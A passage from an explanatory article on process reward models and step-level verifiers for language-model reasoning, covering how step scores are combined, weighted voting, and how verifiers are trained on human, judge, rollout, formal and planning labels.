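| Date Understanding | 55.8 | 63.7 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 47.9 | 48.8 | 56.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 56.0 | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| Coinflip | 58.7 | 72.8 | 64.0 |
| Last Letter | 15.7 | 45.0 | 41.6 |

The combined score beat random choice on every dataset, by 12.6 percentage points on average. Choosing by perplexity alone, without any verifier prompts, beat random choice by 11.2 points, so the prompts added an average of only 1.43. Compared with perplexity alone, the combined score averaged about 5 points higher on six datasets and about 5 points lower on the other three.

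The team shortened the Last Letter puzzle from four words to two because Falcon couldn't manage four, and dropped a tenth dataset, on tracking objects, because every method scored below chance on it. The results therefore describe how Falcon, a 2023 model, performed on problems it could sometimes solve.

### Which checks did the work

To see what each signal contributed, Vacareanu and colleagues repeated the selection with some of them left out. These are the results on mathematics problems:

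| Signals used | GSM8K | SVAMP | AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random chain) | 29.2 | 38.8 | 41.0 |
| Relevance | 33.4 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Arithmetic | 35.6 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Consistency | 33.5 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| All three checks | 43.4 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| Perplexity | 41.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Perplexity and arithmetic | 45.7 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| Perplexity, arithmetic and consistency | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
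| All four | 45.9 | 56.4 | 62.3 |

(Perplexity alone scores 41.5 on GSM8K here and 40.5 in the earlier table, probably because one figure combines perplexities step by step and the other uses the whole chain.)

The three checks complement each other. No single check gets above 36% on GSM8K, but together they reach 43.4%, slightly better than perplexity. On the other two datasets, perplexity alone beats all three checks by 4 to 6 points.

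Dropping the relevance check from the four-signal score raises the GSM8K result from 45.9% to 48.0% but lowers the results on SVAMP and AddSub, so this isn't good evidence that the check is harmful. Among the combinations that work well, perplexity with the arithmetic check takes the least computation. It averages 54.0% across the three datasets, against 54.9% for all four signals, and needs only one prompt per step instead of three.

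The consistency check is less reliable outside mathematics. Used alone, it did worse than random choice on three of the six datasets. The largest drop was on Coinflip, where accuracy fell from 58.7% with random choice to 49.2%, about the same as guessing yes or no. This is possibly because the coin's state keeps changing in a correct solution, so a line saying the coin is now tails up may seem to contradict an earlier line saying it was heads up. Perplexity alone reached 73.4% on Coinflip, and adding the relevance and consistency checks lowered that to 64.0%.

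Weighting each check by its reliability on the task at hand could have avoided this loss. Later work on combining verifiers supports this, although it scores whole answers instead of steps. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) has several models answer yes-or-no questions about different aspects of an answer and counts their approvals equally. This worked well in the paper's own tests, but Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) found in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that equal weights waste a lot of information when verifiers differ in quality. When they combined 33 reward models and prompted judges, weights learned from labelled answers beat a plain average by a mean of 7.8 points and a maximum of 11.2.

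Those weights were learned from the correct labels for every test answer, which nobody has in practice. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, therefore converts all the scores to a common yes-or-no format, discards the weakest verifiers, and estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others. Weaver improved on majority voting by 13.5%. Its method assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, which would be a poor assumption for the 2024 scheme because all its signals come from Falcon.

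### Checking only the first steps, and the cost

Scoring just the start of each chain often works nearly as well as scoring all of it. On GSM8K, checking one step raised accuracy from 29.2% to 30.8%, checking three raised it to 39.4% and checking five to 45.5%, compared with 45.9% for complete chains. Checking two steps was enough to beat random choice on all nine datasets.

On some tasks, checking more steps made the choice of answer worse. Accuracy peaked at 70.6% after three steps on Coinflip and at 51.3% after two on Last Letter, the latter about 10 points above the result for complete chains. Vacareanu and colleagues suggest using early scores to guide a search, so that a system could abandon poor chains before finishing them. They didn't test this, since they generated all 40 chains in full before scoring any.

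The savings in computation could be considerable because checking steps takes many model replies. If a chain has six steps and the model answers each of three prompts five times per step, judging 40 chains takes 3,600 replies for one problem. The experiments used about ten weeks on a cloud machine with eight graphics processors. The team said it wanted to find out whether models could detect their own mistakes at all, even inefficiently, rather than to find the best use of a computing budget.

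### Product, mean, minimum or last step?

Most later work uses process reward models, but their step scores still have to become one number. The common rules treat a single bad step very differently, especially in a long chain:

| Rule | Steps scoring 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 | The same, then 17 steps scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.945 |
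| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Last step | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With the geometric mean or the ordinary mean, an error lowers the overall score less as the chain gets longer. The product avoids this, but it gives longer chains lower scores even when their steps are equally good. Five steps scoring 0.95 each have a product of 0.77, while twenty such steps have a product of 0.36.

That penalty is correct if each score is the probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps are right. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these scores is then the probability that the whole chain is right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a model to estimate these conditional probabilities. They used it to choose among 32 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 56.6% of the chosen answers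 were right. A conventional process reward model trained on the same data reached 55.2%. Falcon's scores in the 2024 scheme are only the share of favourable replies to a narrow question, so the same justification doesn't apply to them.

The product also has a practical weakness, since deleting any step that scores below 1 raises it if the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below the mean. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, gives an example with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, or 43%, and the geometric mean from 0.82 to 0.87, or 5%.

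In practice the other scores do change, because the verifier rescores the shortened text. Zheng tested the effect with seven verifiers and pools of 32 solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. Zheng deleted one step from a solution, replaced another candidate in the pool with the edited copy, and recorded whether the selection changed. For every verifier on both datasets, the selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. For the Qwen verifier, the gap was only 1 or 2 points.

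This instability had almost no effect on accuracy in the original pools. With the Qwen verifier, the product and the geometric mean each selected correct answers to 447 of 500 GSM8K questions. On MATH-500, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. The two rules selected different solutions to 216 of the MATH-500 questions, but in 149 of those cases both solutions had the right answer. The choice of rule therefore matters more for getting sound reasoning than for getting the right final answer.

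Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how the verifier was trained. Taking the product or minimum makes sense for verifiers trained on people's or models' judgements of whether each step is correct. Other verifiers are trained to predict whether a solution will eventually reach the right answer. Their score for the last step already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying the scores counts the same information repeatedly.

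Their results only partly support this. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks when each verifier picked one of eight solutions:

| Verifier | What it learned from | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Eventual success | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Eventual success | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Eventual success | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
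| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Both eventual success and a model's judgements | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The first verifier's results fit the argument, but the two RLHFlow verifiers did best with the product even though they also learned from eventual success. The differences are small, less than 2 points in every row.

Reasonable rules also performed similarly in other comparisons. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared using the last step's score with using the product of all step scores for four solvers, and found average differences of a point or less. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, while the maximum did badly because one excellent step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The paper still uses the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. *Grounding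 the Score* found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules. Any of these rules except the maximum is probably safe, but a quick test on the chosen verifier is worthwhile.

The rule matters more when it is part of training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a verifier from final answers alone by combining its estimates of the chance of error at each step. When they used only the highest estimate, which corresponds to the minimum score, the model soon gave meaningful output only at the final step. They replaced this rule with a weighted average that gives more weight to steps with higher chances of error:

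combined error = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

Here pₜ is the estimate at step t, and a smaller α gives the worst step more weight. For estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined error is 0.53 when α is 1 and 0.90 when α is 0.1. Every step keeps some weight, so the model still learns from all of them.

### Letting the solutions vote

Picking the single best-scoring chain leaves out useful information about how many chains agree on an answer. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses only that agreement. It samples several chains and returns the most common final answer. Weighted voting combines agreement with verifier scores by adding up the scores of all the chains that reach each answer.

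Vacareanu and colleagues compared weighted and majority voting on the same sets of randomly chosen chains. Weighted voting did better in 78 of 81 comparisons, though they describe the improvement as slight. The comparisons overlap because they cover up to ten chains on the same nine datasets, so the 78 wins are weaker evidence than wins in 78 independent experiments. Weighting votes by perplexity alone didn't help, so the verifier prompts added information here that perplexity lacked.

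Another test compared a vote among the highest-scoring chains with a vote among randomly chosen chains. The high-scoring chains did better, but the comparison slightly favored them because the system had picked them from all 40. A majority vote among all 40 would have been a stronger baseline, but the published plots stop at ten chains.

Adding raw scores may not be the best way to weight votes. Consider seven invented solutions to the ticket problem, four of which make the tempting mistake of discounting every ticket:

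| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores | Sum after subtracting 0.5 from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 476 (right) | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 456 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 480 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Majority voting returns 456. Weighted voting does too, because the scores of four mediocre solutions add up to more than those of two good ones. Choosing the highest score returns 480. Only the method in the last column gives the right answer, because it counts a poor solution against the answer that solution reaches.

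Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive a rule of this kind from probability theory. They weight each vote by

w = log [P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

where q is the chance that the solver gets the question right and m is the number of different answers proposed. The first term is positive if right solutions receive this score more often than wrong ones. The second is larger for a more reliable solver. Suppose that 5% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones receive a certain low score, that q is one half and that m is 5. The terms are −2.08 and 1.39, so the vote has a weight of −0.69 and counts against its answer.

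Kuang and colleagues estimated the best weights for combinations of five solvers and seven verifiers. The weights differed considerably between combinations and were often negative for low scores. They then fitted a simpler rule on questions with known answers, using 1,000 questions for the larger dataset and 100 for MATH-500. This rule did better than ordinary weighted voting with 37% of the computation on the larger dataset and 21% on MATH-500. It is somewhat less general, because its weights suit one solver and one verifier and fitting them requires labelled questions.

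The derivation also assumes that a solver's attempts are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely. Real solvers repeat the same mistakes, as in the example above, and more samples don't necessarily help. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that in the worst case, weighted voting can fail however many solutions the system samples, even when every score is accurate. This happens when right solutions are so rare that mediocre ones, which still get some weight, outvote them. Voting usually does well in practice, though. *SCAN* (2025), for example, got better results from weighting votes by each chain's minimum or last step score than from picking the chain with the highest minimum.

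### Smaller gains for stronger solvers

How much a verifier helps depends strongly on the solver. Jia and colleagues had their verifier choose among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and compared its choices with majority voting:

| Solver | Majority vote | Verifier's choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 22.8 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.2 | 67.8 | 4.6 |
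| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 71.4 | 0.8 |

A weak solver often produces a right answer that is outnumbered by wrong ones, so a verifier has many chances to improve on a majority vote. When a stronger solver's most common answer is usually right, choosing a different one is more likely to be a mistake.

Some verifiers do worse than voting. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that majority voting among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 66.2%. None of the existing process reward models they tested beat that average, but their own new models did, the smaller with 67.6% and the larger with 69.3%. In the closest equivalent to a prompted step verifier, they asked an ordinary language model to mark each step right or wrong, then picked the solution with the highest share of right steps. Two models reached 65.3% and 65.5% this way, slightly below majority voting.

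*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) tested weighted voting with newer models that write long chains of reasoning. Each model produced 64 chains for every question in the 2025 AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions and in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The verifier was the smaller model by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues.

| Solver and test | Majority vote | Weighted by process reward model | Weighted by internal-state scorer |
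|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT | 65.0 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 68.1 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 70.0 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 |

The process reward model improved on the plain vote by an average of 0.8 points, with one tie and one loss. The 0.8-point gain on AIME amounts to one extra right answer in 120, since the test ran its 30 questions four times. The last column comes from a small scorer that reads the solver's internal activations at each step instead of its text. It gained 3.3 points on average and adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the solver's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

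## How is a step verifier trained?

Developers of a process reward model must choose its output, either a number or a written check that ends in a verdict, and the source of its training labels. Choosing the source is harder, because human annotation is expensive and the most common substitute does not measure whether a step is correct.

### Classifiers

A classifier starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs a number. The model reads the question and the solution, and at the last token of each step the new layer gives a score r between 0 and 1. If the label y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the usual training loss is cross-entropy:

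loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a wrong step, a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. If the labels are fractions, developers can use the squared error (r − y)² instead. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* also describes a loss for pairs of steps, which needs only a judgement of which step is better. If step u is better than step v and the model gives them raw scores f(u) and f(v), the loss is −log σ(f(u) − f(v)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

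A classifier scores a step without generating text, so it uses little compute but can't explain a low score.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

A generative verifier keeps the layer that predicts tokens and uses it to write a critique. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a verifier called ThinkPRM that discusses each step in turn and ends each discussion with "correct" or "incorrect". If the tokens of a training check are x₁, …, xₙ, the loss is the standard one for language models:

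loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | question, solution, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The checks in ThinkPRM's training set average 1,037 tokens, and only a few of those tokens are verdicts, so most of the loss comes from the reasoning around the verdicts. Some verifiers fall between the two forms. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that writes only a verdict for each step and another that writes a rationale first.

To turn a written verdict into a score, software reads the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible verdict tokens:

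r = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. ThinkPRM computes this score once per solution, after software adds the question "Is the solution correct?" to the end of the check. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes it for every step, and can also check a step several times and average the scores. If three checks give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.47, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the step counts as wrong.

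Khalifa and colleagues found that these scores cluster near 0 and 1, partly because a model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict token. They also noticed that after ThinkPRM labeled one step incorrect, it was more likely to label later steps incorrect too.

GenPRM writes an analysis and a short program. Software runs the program, and GenPRM reads the output before giving its verdict. To measure how much writing these helps, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the same 23,000 examples to answer only yes or no. That model had an average first-error F1 of 60.0% on *ProcessBench*, compared with 75.2% for GenPRM. Averaging eight checks per step raised GenPRM's score to 80.5%. With eight checks, a version trained only on the analyses scored 78.8% and one trained only on the programs scored 69.6%, so most of the benefit comes from reasoning in words.

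### Filtering the written checks

Generative verifiers learn from written checks, which usually come from another model. Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write four checks of each solution they sampled from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for every step. They kept a check only if it had a readable verdict for every step, all its verdicts matched the human labels and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels.

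They also tried a looser filter, which required only that the last verdict agree with whether the final answer was right. This kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for a larger run of the strict filter, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse. A check can reject a good second step and still pass the looser filter. Even the strict filter compares only verdicts, so it can keep a check that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason.

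With 14 billion parameters and 8,000 training labels, ThinkPRM beat a classifier built on the same model and trained on all 712,000 PRM800K labels by up to 8 points of macro-F1. ThinkPRM had somewhat more help than those 8,000 labels, because the team also used human labels to reject unsuitable checks and a larger model wrote the reasoning.

ThinkPRM improved partly by learning to finish its checks in the right format. Before training, 13.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs on one set of olympiad problems were unusable, often because the model looped or tried to solve the problem itself. Training cut this to 2.3% and raised macro-F1 from 72.8% to 87.3%. The smallest model's macro-F1 rose from 5.0% to 76.3%. It started far below the 39.1% expected from guessing because over half of its outputs were unusable.

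### Where step labels come from

| Source | How a step gets its label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Annotators mark it good, neutral or bad | Slow and expensive |
| A stronger model | The model judges each step | Passes on that model's mistakes |
| Rollouts | A solver continues from the step many times, and software counts the right answers | Measures later success |
| Formal tools and planners | A program tests the step against exact rules | Needs problems written in a formal language |

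PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known human-labelled set. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that annotators qualified for the project if they agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of these human labels could also be wrong. That limit is inferred from the entry requirement, not measured.

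A stronger model can label reasoning steps much more cheaply than human annotators, and in subjects for which annotators are hard to find. VersaPRM, a verifier for subjects such as law and economics, is trained on such labels. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that this merely transfers the stronger model's abilities to the verifier.

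Labeling steps with rollouts requires only a question with a known final answer. For each step, a solver receives the solution up to and including that step and completes it n times. If k completions reach the right answer, the soft label is k/n. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The labels in Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset of about 440,000 solutions, come from rollouts.

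### A wrong step with a high label

The ticket problem, where the discount starts after the tenth ticket and the right answer is 476 dollars, shows how rollouts can go wrong. Suppose a solution contains this step:

"A discounted ticket costs 38 dollars, so he pays 12 × 38 = 456 dollars."

The solver continues from there eight times. In six of them, it writes something like "Wait, the discount applies only after the tenth ticket", recalculates and answers 476. In the other two, it answers 456. The step is wrong, but its soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and its hard label is 1.

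The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems, where a solver can fail after a correct step. If it has a 10% chance of success from that step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which gives the step a hard label of 0. More attempts make this less likely but make it more likely that a wrong step is labeled correct. If the solver has a 20% chance of repairing a wrong step, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 83% of the time, and at least one of 32 will 99.9% of the time.

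### Future success and present correctness

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran into this problem when they trained verifiers on rollouts from about 500,000 questions. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they argue that such training produces a value model, which predicts whether a solution will eventually succeed. A process reward model should instead judge whether the current step is correct, and that doesn't depend on which model continues the solution.

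They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. For each version, the table gives the first-error F1 on the easiest part and one of the hardest parts of *ProcessBench*, the average F1 over all four parts, and the average accuracy on seven mathematics tests when the model picked one of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Average of four parts | Best of eight |
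|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (their own) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The second and third rows use the same solutions with different labels, so they give the fairest comparison. Rollout labels worked better on easy problems, but judge labels worked far better on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on the team's own rollouts passed only 41.3% of flawless solutions, compared with 97.1% for the verifier trained on judge labels. This gap would be expected if the solver often failed to finish hard problems even after correct steps. The human-labelled set did best on average with the least data, but its solutions came from a different model, so the labels may not explain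 the whole difference.

The ranking is different in the best-of-eight column, where the verifier trained on the team's own rollouts comes first. Best-of-eight selection is judged by the final answer, so a verifier can score well by predicting whether the answer is right, even if it ignores the steps. *ProcessBench* includes 521 solutions with right answers but wrong steps, which test whether a verifier can find errors in the reasoning. On these, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd found the first error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the existing verifiers they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that these verifiers were mostly grading the answer.

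### Keeping labels on which two methods agree

Since rollouts and judges tend to make different mistakes, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. The verifier trained on them was much better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge labels. The filter therefore reduced the computation needed for training, but not for labelling, because both methods still had to label every solution.

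Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels add noise by giving many correct steps a value below 1. They also tried stricter hard labels, which counted a step as correct only if a larger share of its eight rollouts succeeded. Results got worse as the required share rose, so labeling good steps as wrong may harm training more than labeling bad steps as correct.

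The finished verifiers were trained with hard labels and the agreement filter. On *ProcessBench*, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average first-error F1 of 73.5%, and the 72-billion-parameter model had 78.3%. The filter doesn't account for all of the improvement over earlier verifiers, because the team also used far more data. Such a filter can't remove errors that both methods make, and it probably discards many of the hardest examples.

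GenPRM's training data goes through a similar filter, which discards about 51% of it, but rollouts are converted to labels differently. Zhao and colleagues divide the solver's success rate after a step by its success rate before the step, and label the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If the solver succeeded in all eight attempts before the 456-dollar step and in six of eight after it, the ratio would be 0.75, and the method would rightly label the step incorrect. They also run more rollouts on harder problems, up to 128 per step. Average first-error F1 was 73.2% with ordinary hard labels and 75.2% with the ratio, but it fell to 72.3% when the ratio had to be at least 1.

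### Correcting noisy labels

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared rollout labels with human labels on PRM800K test solutions, using seven Qwen models for the rollouts. The rollout labels were only 61% to 67% accurate. Larger models didn't produce better labels, with an F1 of 0.55 for a general model of 32 billion parameters and 0.70 for a mathematics model of 1.5 billion. This may be because a strong model corrects more of the errors during the rollout, so the labels miss them.

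The first remedy uses a language model as a judge to read every successful rollout and look for later steps that correct the step being labelled. A rollout with such a correction no longer counts as a success for that step. In the ticket example, all six successes would become failures and the label would fall from 1 to 0. With hard labels, though, the judge has to find every correction, because one remaining success keeps the label at 1. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this relabelling raised the F1 of the labels by 3 to 16 points, depending on the solver.

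The second remedy deals with errors that remain, especially correct steps with low labels. Xie and colleagues train a verifier on the corrected labels and use it to score the training data. If a score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score. For example, if a step has a label of 0 and the verifier scores it 0.9, the new label is 0.9. They then train again on the updated labels and repeat the process.

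They tested both remedies on 128,000 solutions with about a million steps. Average first-error F1 on *ProcessBench* was 30.4% with plain rollout labels, 44.3% after the first remedy and 57.4% after both. This large improvement required no human step labels, but 57.4% is still well below the 73.5% that Zhang and colleagues reached with more data and a much larger judge. One risk of the second remedy is that a verifier that has learned a systematic error from its labels could write that error back into them with greater confidence.

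### Exact labels from logic and planning

Formal tools avoid most of this noise by using problems where a program can decide whether a step is right. Kamoi and colleagues used Z3, which tests logical formulas, and Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs. Suppose the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and a model has to determine whether C follows. It writes two steps:

1. A and "if A then B" imply B.
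2. B and "if A then B" imply C.

Z3 searches for a way to make the statements before "imply" true and the conclusion false. No such case exists for the first step, so it is correct. For the second step, B can be true while C is false, so the step is wrong. C does follow from the premises, but the model used the wrong rule to derive it. Rollouts would probably miss this error because a solver could easily continue from there to the right answer.

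Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labelled steps, half correct and half wrong, and trained two small models on them. They tested the models on mathematical solutions from *ProcessBench*, which are written in ordinary prose. Training raised AUROC, the chance that a verifier scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gains were smaller, averaging between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points, when the verifiers picked one of seven solutions to logic and mathematics problems.

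Pisano and Navigli take their labels from planning problems, such as moving discs in the Tower of Hanoi or pushing boxes through a maze. Each problem has a starting position, a goal and exact rules for what every action does. A planning program finds a shortest solution, and software also samples random actions at each stage. It then gives every action one of five labels:

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
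| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Means going back to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Is allowed but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Is part of a shortest solution | 1 |

Fixed templates turn the actions into sentences. The resulting dataset has 14,714 problems and 984,974 steps. Because the sentences sound unnatural, Pisano and Navigli mixed this data with PRM800K or Math-Shepherd, and also used it to continue training an existing Qwen verifier. The table shows average first-error F1 before and after adding the planning data. The MR-Ben test covers several subjects, but its column leaves out mathematics.

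| Model and original training data | *ProcessBench* | MR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Llama 8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Finished Qwen 7B verifier | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4% on *ProcessBench*, which is the mean of the four relative gains and comes mostly from the first row. The gains outside mathematics are more consistent and perhaps more useful for a general-purpose verifier, though the scores are still low. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of exact labels from the effect of more varied data.

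The five labels also mix validity with usefulness. An action that breaks the rules is like an invalid step, while an unnecessary detour is more like a valid step that contributes little. A verifier trained on a single scale may therefore give a low score to a sound but roundabout argument.

Pisano and Navigli also argue that graded labels suit training with squared error. Their Qwen verifier, trained this way on PRM800K alone, scored 60.6%, compared with 56.5% for an earlier classifier built on the same model and dataset. But the two differed in their labels as well as their loss, because the earlier classifier treated neutral steps as correct, while theirs kept neutral as a separate value. Their verifier also passed only 56.0% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, while the earlier classifier passed 87.3%.

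### Training without labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a method called uPRM that uses neither step labels nor known final answers. It starts from a language model's own expectations about which steps are correct. Software inserts a plus sign after each step that it supposes to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then reads the probability that the model gives each sign. Suppose that, for a three-step solution, the model gives plus signs probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in turn. The possible positions of the first error then have these scores:

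| Supposed first error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.25 |

The method scores several solutions together in one long text, with the earlier ones serving as worked examples for the later ones. The model gives very high scores when every solution has its supposed error in the same position, so the developers had to add a correction. They then use reinforcement learning to train a classifier to choose error positions with high joint scores. The finished classifier evaluates each solution separately.

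Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to produce the scores and as the starting point for the classifier. Compared with using the same model to score each solution alone, their method raised first-error F1 on *ProcessBench* from 49.8% to 58.3% on the easiest part and from 26.6% to 39.8% on the hardest. They acknowledge that uPRM may be worse than the best supervised verifiers at locating errors.

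The verifier trained without labels did about as well as supervised verifiers at choosing among eight solutions, averaging 60.1% compared with 60.0% to 60.8%. The narrow range suggests that this test barely separates good verifiers from mediocre ones, so the result is weak evidence that labels are unnecessary. The results on finding errors are more convincing because they show that a model can learn to judge solutions better than it does when scoring them one at a time.

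### Training for more than one criterion

Most of these verifiers give each step a single score, which can't distinguish a false step from a useless one. ReasonEval, the verifier introduced in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, gives two scores by keeping the three kinds of label in PRM800K. A positive step is correct and helps to solve the problem, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, and a negative step is wrong. The model outputs a probability for each class, and software calculates:

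validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, validity is 0.9 and redundancy is 0.3. A whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps. In the ticket solution, the line about Mr. Doe's bill should have high validity and high redundancy, while the line with the false total of 478 should have low validity.

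Xia, Li and colleagues tested their verifier, ReasonEval, on 159 solutions with correct answers, 83 of which contained a wrong step. The best version identified the flawed solutions with a macro-F1 of 79.6%, compared with 73.2% for a prompted GPT-4. Label quality mattered here too. A Mistral model trained on PRM800K scored 78.0%, while one trained on Math-Shepherd, which has about six times as many solutions, scored 70.1%.

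Redundancy was much harder to judge. On 300 solutions, half of them with redundant steps, the best version reached a macro-F1 of only 61.6%, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4, even though the solutions came from the test portion of PRM800K and their style and labels should have resembled its training data. Models that were better at solving mathematics problems were also better at judging validity, but not redundancy. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be correct rather than concise, and also consider redundancy inherently more ambiguous.

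Researchers still use the 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval to check whether shortening a model's reasoning makes the reasoning worse. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) reports that, by ReasonEval's scores, its method produced less redundant reasoning than a competing method on all six mathematics tests and more valid reasoning on most of them. The redundancy result deserves less confidence because ReasonEval detected redundancy poorly in its own evaluation.

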